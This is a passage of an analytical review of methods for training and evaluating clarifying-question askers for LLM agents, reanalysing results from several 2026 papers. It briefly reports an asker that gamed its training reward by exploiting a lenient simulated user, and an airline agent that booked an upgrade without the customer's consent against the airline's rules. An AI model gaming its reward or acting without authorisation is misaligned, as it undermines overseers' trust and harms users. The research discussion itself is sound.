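*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an asker of this second kind on τ-Bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline by calling software tools. The asker is a separate small model, Qwen3-1.7B. After each tool call, it reads the conversation and either asks the customer one question or asks nothing.

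They trained it with a reward for making the customer's goal easier to predict:

R = (1/L) × [ log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x) ]

Here G is the customer's complete goal, written as a text of L tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, Q is the question, and A is the reply. The asker's own model computes the probabilities. Dividing by L gives an average per token, so a long goal doesn't produce a higher score just because it is long.

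In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and to pay with a particular gift card. Before any question, the goal's tokens have an average log-probability of −3.26. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange lowers this to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking for the payment method gets the gift card number and raises the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65, so each token of the goal becomes about 1.9 times as probable on average. But the second reply also describes both pairs of sneakers, so some of the reward may come from details that the question didn't request.

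An early attempt at training went wrong because the simulated customer was too generous. It answered vague questions by revealing the next part of the goal, so the asker learned to keep asking whether there was any additional information. Deng and colleagues then trained the asker with a stricter customer, who answered such questions with "No, that's all," but still tested it with the ordinary customer.

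The test had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Five agents each worked under three conditions: without questions, with questions from an ordinary Qwen3-8B, and with questions from the trained asker. The success rates below weight the two groups of tasks equally.

| Agent | No questions | Qwen3-8B asks | Trained asker | Gain from trained asker | Its questions per task | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
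| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% | 2.4 | 1.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 2.5 | 2.6 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 4.3 | 0.5 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% | 6.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Average of the rows | 23.6% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 3.4 | 1.2 | +0.3 |

Deng and colleagues report an average gain of 3.7 percentage points for 0.3 extra steps, but the rows they report average to 3.4 points. Counting every task equally, instead of giving the 50 airline tasks half the weight, lowers the gain to about 2.6 points. The average of 0.3 extra steps is correct, but the individual changes range from 4.5 fewer steps to 4.2 more.

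One solver isn't enough to compare two askers. The trained asker beat Qwen3-8B by 3 to 6 points with four of the solvers but by only 0.1 points with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test with DeepSeek-V3.2 alone would have made the two askers look equal.

The researchers conclude that more capable agents make better use of the answers. The gains are largest with the two strongest agents, but DeepSeek-V3.2's 6.4-point gain comes from one more shop task and six more airline tasks, and a difference of six tasks in 50 could easily be chance. The questions also differed between agents because the asker reacts to their tool calls. It asked customers five times as many questions when the agent was Qwen3-32B as when it was DeepSeek-R1. The gains therefore depend on both how well each agent uses answers and which answers it got.

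In a further run, Qwen3-8B received the customer's complete goal at the start and still succeeded on only 18% of tasks. Deng and colleagues note that on the airline tasks, the success rate was higher with the trained asker (17.3%) than with the complete goal (16%). They suggest that the agent copes better with information that arrives bit by bit. That may be true, but the difference is less than one task in 50.

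They also tried two other rewards on the same small model:

| Reward used in training, with Qwen3-8B as the agent | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained asker) | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| A judge model's rating of the question | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| log P(G \| x, Q, A) alone | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| The full reward R | 18.3% | 17.3% |

The second row is further evidence against training an asker on how its questions read. The third row is harder to explain. The researchers attribute the fall to the missing subtraction, but their training method only compares questions proposed at the same point in a conversation, where log P(G | x) is the same for every candidate. Subtracting it therefore can't change which question scores highest. Any real effect must come from how the two rewards score the decision to stay silent.

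Individual conversations can show what the averages hide. In one, a customer wanted a better cabin for "up to $600", which might have meant the cost of the upgrade or the total fare. The asker's question cleared this up, and the agent then checked the price correctly, but it had already booked the upgrade without the customer's explicit consent, which broke the airline's rules. Deng and colleagues class this as a good question followed by a failure of execution. The timing was also at fault, because the asker can speak only after a tool call.

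### Crediting the reply with a frozen reader

Crossing askers with solvers gives averages over whole benchmarks. Li and colleagues wanted a score for each question in a conversation, so that training could reward the good ones individually. CIGAsk gets it from the frozen scoring model mentioned at the start, here called the reader. The reader scores the correct answer *y** twice, once with the conversation *h* up to and including the user's reply *u*, and once with only that reply deleted. The credit for the question is the difference:

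IG = log P_ref(*y** | *h*) − log P_ref(*y** | *h* without *u*)

The researchers limit the result to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiply it by 0.3 before adding it to the other rewards. Suppose the query asks for an amount from a table covering 2018 and 2019, and the asker wants to know which year:

| Reply (invented probabilities) | P without reply | P with reply | IG | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
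| Gives the right year | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Repeats the query | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the wrong year | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.15 |
| Gives the right year, but the sum is too hard | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The first and last rows earn the same reward because the probability doubles in both, and a logarithm measures ratios. But the chance of a correct answer rises by 40 points in one and by 1 point in the other, so the score is not a clarification gain in the usual sense. Its advantage is that it rewards progress on hard queries, where the solver would still fail and scoring by success would give no credit.

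Deleting only the reply can also give a yes/no question a low score. If the asker says "Do you mean 2019?" and the user says "Yes", the reader can still see "2019" in the question when the reply is deleted. It may lean towards that year anyway, in which case the "Yes" would add little to the score. The reward used by Deng and colleagues removes both the question and the reply, so it would credit the whole exchange. Two scores called information gain may therefore disagree about yes/no questions.

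Freezing the reader keeps the scoring standard constant. When Li and colleagues let the model in training do the scoring, token-overlap F1 on PACIFIC, a set of queries about financial reports, fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The model asked about 23% of the ambiguous queries, compared with 87% with the frozen reader. The difference is very large, but its exact size is uncertain because they ran each version once.

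The credit has one obvious gap, which is that a model that never asks never receives any. The researchers therefore added a bonus for the decision itself. The model gains 0.3 for asking at least one question about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for correctly answering a clear query at once. They tested each reward with and without the other, which makes another crossed design:

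| 7B model on PACIFIC | F1 | F1 where it asked | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Credit for replies only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Bonus for asking only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |

All four versions were also rewarded for the F1 of the final answer. The credit for replies added 0.053 without the bonus and 0.051 with it, so the two barely interacted. The bonus mostly changed how often the model asked, but without it, about twice as many questions went wrong, typically because the model answered its own question before the user could reply.

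These results are good evidence that the recipe works as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the questions, because the same model asks and answers. Training could have made it better at reading financial tables. The F1 score on the cases where CIGAsk asked a question doesn't isolate that effect either. Only about 16% of the queries in PACIFIC are ambiguous, and CIGAsk asked about most of them, but roughly 60% of the queries it asked about were clear. A fairer test of the questions would give the saved conversations to an answering model that wasn't involved in the training.

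Any measure of the realised gain requires the correct answer, but CIGAsk's credit also requires that answer to be a text. Many different programs can be correct for the same task, so the probability of one reference program would be a poor measure of whether the reader could write another correct one.

The credit also depends on what this one reader can do with the answer. If the reader can't do the calculation even when it is given the year, the right question gets no credit. If a stronger solver would have guessed the year, the credit overstates how much the question helps that solver. Scoring each reply with several frozen readers would show how much the credit depends on the choice of reader.

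### Working out which details matter

To reward questions when training CLARITI, Vijayvargiya and colleagues looked for properties of a question that predict success and take little compute to check. Because the output is a program, they could have run the solver instead, but every set of questions would have needed a complete run by a coding agent, with up to 30 rounds of work and thousands of tokens in each. A pass or fail at the end also wouldn't have shown why the questions had helped or not.

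To find out which kinds of information matter, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Suppose an issue can include an error message, a description of the expected behaviour, or both:

| Information available (invented figures) | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Error message | 36% |
| Expected behaviour | 24% |
| Both | 44% |

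The error message adds 16 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. The expected behaviour adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 6. The two values sum to 24 points, the whole difference between neither and both. With more than two kinds of information, the formula averages over every order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

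Here *n* is the number of kinds, S is any set of kinds that excludes *i*, and v(S) is the success rate when only the information in S is available. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the kinds in S come before *i*.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran the agent on 700 shortened issues without any questions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete issues. The researchers then fitted three statistical models that predict success from six yes/no entries, one for each kind of information, and calculated how much each entry contributed to the predictions. Error information contributed most (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). These figures rank the kinds of information but aren't percentage-point changes in the success rate. They are averages of absolute values, so a kind of information that made the agent fail more often would also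 score highly.

The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers call the order indicative. They report that the models predict success with over 80% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. That baseline can't be right for these runs. If 23.7% succeeded, always guessing failure would be correct 76.3% of the time, and the models' advantage would be much smaller.

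A second inconsistency affects the paper's argument. The text claims that the most frequently missing information isn't the most useful, because expected behaviour is missing from 65% of badly underspecified issues and error information from only 33%. The paper's table of categories reverses these percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, and an asker that prioritised questions by frequency alone would already ask for it first.

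### A reward made of four parts

The researchers turned these findings into a reward for a set of questions. It is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the request.
- **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble each other or questions about other issues.
- **Answerability:** the share that the full issue can answer.
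- **Relevance:** the average weight of the categories the questions ask about, with the weights in proportion to the Shapley results.

A judge model checks the scores in this order. A set of questions that falls below the threshold at one stage gets zero for the later stages. The order matters because each check removes questions that could undeservedly score well on the next. For example, a question about something the request already contains is easy to answer, so it would score well on answerability if the first check hadn't removed it.

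For the issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI generated requests for screenshots, a reproducible example and the software versions. The judge labelled all three answerable. With the published weights, their relevance is (0.340 + 0.143 + 0.163) / 3 = 0.215. If the set also scored 1 for non-redundancy and diversity, its reward would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.215) / 4 = 0.80.

Training moved the questions towards error information, as intended:

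| Information asked for | Weight | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 6.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 29.9% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version or environment | 0.163 | 11.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 | 24.7% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 24.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

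The fit isn't perfect. Implementation details have the second-highest weight, but CLARITI asked about them less than either GPT-5 model did. The answerability score may have discouraged such questions, since users often can't answer them.

The final test did measure success, and it used the same coding agent throughout. The last column below is the number of questions multiplied by the answerable share, so it is approximate.

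| Asker | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable share | Answerable questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – | 0 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% | 1.8 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% | 1.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% | 1.1 |

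CLARITI's clearest achievement was to get about the same result as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Given the study's standard errors, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues go further, arguing from the second row that unanswerable questions "actively degrade performance" by filling the agent's context with useless text. But 24.4% is slightly above the 22.4% the agent achieved without questions, and harmful questions should have pushed it below that. GPT-5 nano is also a counterexample. Its questions were no more answerable than those in the second row, and it asked about twice as many unanswerable ones, yet the agent solved more issues.

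The claim could still be true if a few useful answers made up for the damage. A direct test would be to delete only the unanswerable questions and their replies from the saved conversations, then run the same agent again. If the agent succeeded more often, the deleted text had been hurting its performance.

Using one agent throughout makes these comparisons easier to interpret, but nobody knows whether the ranking would hold with another agent. The relevance weights have the same limitation because they describe the information that this agent lacked. An agent better at finding faults by reading the code might gain less from an error message and more from a description of the expected behaviour. The researchers also estimated the weights from versions of the same collection of issues they later used for the test.

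### Comparing asking with carrying on

A method from October 2026 does use success as the training signal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define the value of a question as the difference between two futures of the same conversation:

g(*h*, *z*) = Q(*h*, *z*) − V(*h*)

*h* is the conversation so far, and *z* is the detail to ask about, such as a budget. Q is the expected score if the agent first gets an answer about *z*, and V is the expected score if it continues however it chooses. V includes the effect of any questions the agent would ask on its own, so a question it was already about to ask has a value of roughly zero. This makes the baseline stricter than the hidden condition.

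The researchers use a small example to show how this differs from information gain. An agent has to guess the result of a coin toss and scores 1 if it is right. The user knows the result and also has a random number from 1 to 100. Asking for the number yields 6.6 bits of information but leaves the agent's expected score at 0.5. Asking about the coin yields only 1 bit but raises the expected score to 1. If a second agent always guesses heads, whatever the user replies, the same question about the coin, with the same answer, adds nothing to its expected score, although it added 0.5 to the first agent's.

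To estimate the value, the program restarts the conversation several times from the same point, with the same user goal and the same agent. In some runs it asks about *z* first, and in others it lets the agent carry on. The estimate is the average score with the question minus the average score without it. The estimate for any one question is very noisy. With two pass-or-fail runs on each side and success rates near 50%, the standard error is 0.5, so a worthless question could easily produce an estimate of 0.5. Huang and colleagues therefore use many such estimates to train a second model, the controller, to predict a question's value without extra runs. The controller then asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

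The agent learns from the same runs, which changes the value of the questions. Asking becomes more worthwhile as the agent gets better at using answers, and less so as it gets better at managing without them. The researchers therefore keep retraining the controller. When they froze it after its first round of training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across the six settings they tried.

With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings of the main test. On a set of travel-planning tasks it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. Several of its other leads were about a point or less, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points over three runs, so each is weak evidence on its own.

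One of the alternatives, which used the reward from Deng and colleagues, scored 43.8% on the travel tasks. On the shop tasks of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench, it scored 18.0%, below the untrained model's 20.9%. This was a rival team's version on a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result. A closer comparison kept CLEAT's training the same and changed only the signal used to choose which questions to try. Huang and colleagues' own value signal improved all six settings over using no signal. An information-gain signal improved four, but lowered the airline and telecom scores by 3.3 and 2.0 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for its work.

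CLEAT handles the link between asking and solving by training both together, but this makes it harder to tell which improved. When the researchers removed the controller and let the trained agent choose its own questions, it still scored 59.5% on the travel tasks, keeping about two thirds of CLEAT's lead over the best alternative. The trained agent might be choosing better questions, using the answers better, or planning better trips. Giving the controller's questions to both the original agent and the trained one would help separate these explanations.

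The method also depends on simulated users and on a fixed procedure that lists the details the controller may ask about. It is easy to restart a conversation with a simulated user from the same point, but a real person would remember already answering the question.

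## Why good questions can barely change success

CLEAT's controller asks no question when it predicts that no answer would raise the score. Such cases can be common even when a sensible question exists. An answer can turn failure into success only in runs where the solver would otherwise have got the detail in question wrong and would have succeeded with the right one.

### The most that one answer can add

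Suppose a request leaves out one detail. Let *g* be the chance that the solver guesses it correctly, *c* its success rate when it knows the detail, and *w* its success rate after a wrong guess. Without an answer,

hidden = g × c + (1 − g) × w

If the user gives a true answer and the solver follows it, the success rate is *c*. Subtracting gives

largest gain = c − [g × c + (1 − g) × w] = (1 − g)(c − w)

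The first factor is the share of runs with a wrong guess, and the second is how much a wrong guess costs.

| Invented task | g | c | w | Hidden | With the answer | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to guess, hard to finish | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 48% | 60% | 12 points |
| Hard to guess, easy to finish | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 27% | 90% | 63 points |

A wrong guess always causes failure in both tasks, so an annotator would mark either question as a key question. But even a perfect asker can gain at most 12 points on the first task.

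Pu and colleagues' priority score, criticality × (1 − guessability), has nearly the same form, but criticality doesn't measure whether the solver could finish the task given the right value.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using averages across tasks can give a badly wrong result. For example, half the tasks might be so easy that the solver always guesses the detail and succeeds, and the other half so hard that it never guesses the detail and fails even when told. The averages of *g* and *c* would both be 0.5, so the formula would give a possible gain of 25 points, but no answer would change the outcome of any task.

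The formula also assumes that a lucky guess is as good as knowing. In one ClarifyCodeBench task, about crossing a walled town by kicking down walls, the annotators removed the rule for kicks near the edge of the map. With the complete rules, the model wrote a fast search. Without the edge rule, it wrote a program that simulated every change to the map and ran out of time. Fang and colleagues suggest that the missing rule lowered the model's confidence in the faster method. In such cases, the largest possible gain from asking is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

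### CONTRA: better questions, a few more working programs

CONTRA, published in October 2026, tries to ask only questions whose answers would change the program. For each candidate question, a model writes two plausible answers that fit the request. If the question concerns the program's behaviour and the request doesn't already answer it, the model writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An answer's output on an input counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for that answer produce it. The question passes if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

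The A + B question would pass, because its two readings always give different results. Requiring two programs to agree prevents a single faulty program from creating a false difference. But a useful question can fail if the chosen inputs happen to miss the difference. CONTRA then asks up to five of the questions that pass, checking after each answer which ones are still needed.

CONTRA's F1 for questions averaged 41.20% over four models, 13.88 points above the best rival. For the two models with published pass@1 scores, Fang and colleagues report much smaller leads of 1.22 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 with GPT-5.5.

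Those leads are probably four programs and two programs. The paper describes 419 underspecified tasks and never mentions a smaller set, but 328 is the only number of tasks up to 419 that could produce all eight published pass rates. With 328 tasks, GPT-5.5's 64.63% would be 212 passing programs and the best rival's 64.02% would be 210.

The next table converts the GPT-5.5 results into counts. The benchmark has 690 key questions, so we can estimate how many questions each method asked from the published precision and recall. In direct prompting, the model decides at each turn whether to ask a question or write the program.

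| Method, with GPT-5.5 | Key questions found | Questions asked | Programs that passed, of 328 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 104 | 176 | 205 |
| *Ask or Assume* | 140 | 408 | 209 |
| ClarifyGPT | 197 | 982 | 210 |
| CONTRA | 253 | 505 | 212 |

CONTRA found nearly two and a half times as many key questions as direct prompting but produced only seven more working programs. The question counts cover all 419 tasks, including 80 complete requests that needed no clarification.

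### Was a larger gain ever likely?

A rough estimate is possible without running any programs. If each key question recovers an equal share of the success lost to missing details, then

predicted gain = extra share of key questions found × gap between full and clarified success

CONTRA's recall with GPT-5.5 was 36.72%, 21.6 points higher than the 15.12% for direct prompting. There is no published gap for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5's gap of 11.4 points on ClarifyCodeBench can be used instead. Multiplying the recall difference by this gap gives a predicted gain of 2.5 points (0.216 × 11.4), and the observed gain was 2.1 points.

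The same calculation works for the other comparisons:

| Model and rival | Extra recall | Predicted gain in pass@1 | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct prompting | 21.6 points | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, *Ask or Assume* | 16.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5, ClarifyGPT | 8.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct prompting | 12.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, *Ask or Assume* | 11.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
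| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ClarifyGPT | 26.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

All six predictions are within about a point of the result, which is surprisingly close for such a crude method. The method assumes that GPT-5's gap applies to two other models and that every key question raises the score equally. It also assumes that GPT-5's own questions added nothing to its clarified score. If GPT-5 had already found 15% of the key questions, the whole gap would be 11.4 / 0.85 = 13.4 points, and the first prediction would rise to 2.9.

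The gap is uncertain too. According to the CONTRA paper, ClarifyCodeBench supplies 80 fully specified tasks, which is consistent with the earlier suggestion that the full scores came from 80 tasks. If GPT-5's full score came from those tasks, the gap has a standard error of about 6 points. Chance also affects the observed gains, which are only 2 to 13 programs. The six comparisons aren't independent, because they share CONTRA's scores.

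Even so, the estimate makes the small gains much less surprising. By the same reasoning, an asker that found every key question would raise CONTRA's pass@1 with GPT-5.5 by only about 7 points.

F1 raised expectations too far because it also rises when an asker leaves out needless questions, which rarely makes a program pass. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA beat ClarifyGPT by 18.9 points in F1 but by only 8.2 in recall. With GPT-5-mini, removing the behaviour check lowered F1 from 35.4% to 32.6% but raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%. The check therefore probably does little for pass@1 and could even lower it slightly, unless the answers to the key questions it rejects don't matter. It clearly spares the user some questions.

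### Five causes and a check for each

The formula also helps an experimenter find out why a particular gain was small.

| Cause | What happens in the formula | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The solver guesses or finds the detail | *g* is close to 1 | Count how many outputs in the hidden condition follow the intended reading |
| The task is too hard even when complete | *c* is close to zero | Run the full condition |
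| The task depends on several missing details | *c* stays low after one answer | Supply the correct answers one at a time, then all together |
| The tests never exercise the detail | *w* is close to *c* | Write a correct program for each possible answer and run them all on the official tests |
| The answer misleads the solver | Success after the answer is below *c* | Compare the replies with the full request, correct the wrong ones and run the solver again |

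**The solver finds the detail.** An agent may find it by searching, as with the file locations in Ambig-SWE, or work it out from the rest of the request. In one ClarifyCodeBench task, a program adds and removes cards from a stack. The annotators deleted the sentence saying that the stack would always have at least one card. But the request still says that the stack starts with 100 cards and that there are at most 100 operations, so it can't run out before the last removal. One model started with an empty stack, and its program crashed. Asking the key question might have prevented the crash, but a solver that reads the request carefully would learn nothing new from the answer.

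A solver may also have memorized the missing sentence. ClarifyCodeBench uses public programming problems, and Fang and colleagues warn that the originals may be in some models' training data. Comparing the gains on problems published before and after a model's training cutoff would give some idea of how much this matters, if the two groups are equally difficult.

**The task is too hard.** In the study behind CLARITI, the agent failed 58.4% of the issues even with the complete text. It would probably have failed most of those whatever the asker said. The average gain over all 250 issues is still correct, but it combines issues the agent could solve with issues it had little chance of solving. The experimenter can separately report the gain on tasks the agent solves with the complete text, using different runs to choose the tasks and to measure the gain.

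**Several details matter together.** Suppose a request lacks two details, the solver has a 30% chance of guessing each correctly, and it fails if either guess is wrong. With both details, it succeeds 90% of the time. Its success rate is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 8% with no answers, 27% with one and 90% with both. The first answer adds 19 points and the second adds 63, although neither question is better than the other.

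More than half of the ClarifyCodeBench tasks lack at least two details. On tasks with exactly two, the best model asked both key questions only 8% of the time. The larger gains on LHAW tasks with two missing segments suggest that agents can do better when they keep asking. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as the number of questions per issue rose, while the share of answerable questions fell. The askers chose how many questions to ask, so harder issues could explain part of that pattern.

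**The tests don't cover the detail.** CONTRA's check is a useful template here, but it runs the programs on inputs that a model writes for the check. A question can pass because its answers lead to different outputs on those inputs, yet not raise task success because the benchmark's tests include no input on which the outputs differ. Running the same two groups of programs on the official tests would show whether this is the case.

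**The answer misleads.** If a share *m* of the replies are wrong and the solver always follows them, success after asking is (1 − m) × c + m × w. The gain is then

gain = (1 − g − m)(c − w)

so asking helps only if wrong replies are rarer than wrong guesses. When the solver already guesses a detail correctly 80% of the time, one wrong reply in five is enough to cancel the whole gain. When the request needs no clarification at all, any wrong reply makes things worse.

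### A benchmark where extra questions didn't help

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 74 tasks, such as finding a place to stay or hiring a freelancer. A language model played users with different backgrounds, from domain experts to older adults. It restated each request as that person might, sometimes omitting requirements or adding new ones, and could answer up to five questions. Task completion was measured as the average share of requirements met. Across nine models, it fell from a mean of 0.689 with the original requests to 0.441 with the restated ones.

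Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked were about a requirement the user had left out, even though there seems to be plenty for questions to recover. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

Missing information wasn't the main problem either. In 1,230 runs, the restated request scored lower than the original. Only 17.1% of those runs lost points solely on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. These are percentages of runs, not of points lost, and they depend on a judge model's labels for which requirements the user had mentioned. Two human annotators agreed with those labels on 85% and 88% of requirements, but much of that agreement could be chance because the judge labeled most requirements as mentioned.

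Agents often failed to meet a requirement even after asking about it. On tasks that involved finding information, they met the requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%) after asking. When the original request stated the same requirements, they met them 61% of the time. Some of this gap therefore came from the reply or from how the agent used it.

Li and colleagues then reran GPT-6 Astra on the same opening requests, but required it to ask at least one question before acting.

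| GPT-6 Astra | Free to choose | Required to ask | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated requests, all tasks | 0.434 | 0.421 | −0.013 (−0.042 to +0.018) |
| Original requests, tasks that change a website | 0.583 | 0.472 | −0.111 (−0.250 to 0.000) |

With the restated requests, the agent asked 2.4 questions and took 9.5 more steps per task, but it did no better. The extra questions didn't bring out the missing requirements. On the information tasks, the share of requirements that the user mentioned at any point fell slightly, from 75.7% to 74.0%. Forcing the agent to ask more often therefore added nothing measurable, but this doesn't compare asking with not asking, because the agent had already asked something in 38% of these runs when it was free to choose.

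The second row covers 36 tasks whose instructions were already complete. Five went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. That could easily be chance, but all five failed for the same reason. The simulated user answered with a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as wanting to confirm by message before hiring someone, and the agent obeyed and never submitted anything.

In the main experiment, one agent reasonably asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, but the website's data were for 2024, and all four runs failed. Given the original request, the agent asked nothing and passed. In the formula's terms, every reply was wrong although the agent's own guess was right. A real person might also have named the current year, so the failures were at least partly due to using an old copy of a website.

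The simulated users added details that weren't in the task in 78% of their replies and contradicted the task in 9%. An added detail isn't necessarily a mistake, because real people also have wishes that nobody wrote down. But if the checker uses only the original instruction, an agent that follows an added detail can lose points.

### Not worth asking, or not measured?

A small gain in task success may mean that the question wasn't worth asking, or that the metric didn't capture the improvement. An experimenter can tell which by looking at outputs that passed the tests without the user's answer. If these outputs handle the missing detail as the user intended, the solver didn't need to ask, but if they handle it wrongly, the tests failed to catch the error.

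PersonaCUABench has an example of the second kind. A young user wanted a cheap place for a group to stay, and the original task included sending the link to a group chat. The agent found a place but didn't send the link. It still got full marks because the checker tested only the search criteria, so asking which chat to use could not have raised the score.

The checker can also fail an agent for following the user's instructions. In 138 of the 343 runs that lost points on tasks that change a website, the user had asked for a draft, for a chance to review, or to finish the job personally. The agent correctly stopped, and the checker recorded a failure. If an agent asks "Shall I send it now?" and the user replies "Let me see it first", the question lowers the score even though it prevented something the user didn't want.

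Simulated users, who could see the original instruction when rating, were sometimes unhappy with completed tasks too. Among 646 restated requests that agents completed in full, only 62.7% received the top satisfaction rating of 5, and 25.9% received 3 or less. For the original requests, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. Two human annotators chose exactly the same rating for only about 37% of the outputs, although they were within one point for nearly 80%. The ratings are reasonable evidence that completion and satisfaction differ, but weaker evidence of how much. They also don't show that better questions would have made the users happier, because the forced-question experiment reports results only for completion.

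CONTRA's gain in pass@1 is small mostly because there was little room for improvement. The recall estimate predicts gains of about the observed size, so the result can be explained without assuming that the tests missed many better programs. But pass@1 doesn't measure the effort of answering questions. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA asked about half as many questions as ClarifyGPT and produced two more working programs. Someone who has to answer the questions would probably care more about having fewer of them than about the two extra programs.

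Some benefits of asking a question may appear only later. Fang and colleagues describe an agent that added support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The feature needs version 1.25 or later of another package, urllib3, but Requests still accepted version 1.21.1. The agent never raised the choice between requiring the newer version, warning users, and accepting that the feature won't work for some of them. Three weeks later, a user with version 1.24 complains. That user is invented, so the example doesn't show how often such problems occur, but it suggests a way to look for them. Running the tests with the oldest permitted version of urllib3 would reveal the problem before anyone complained.
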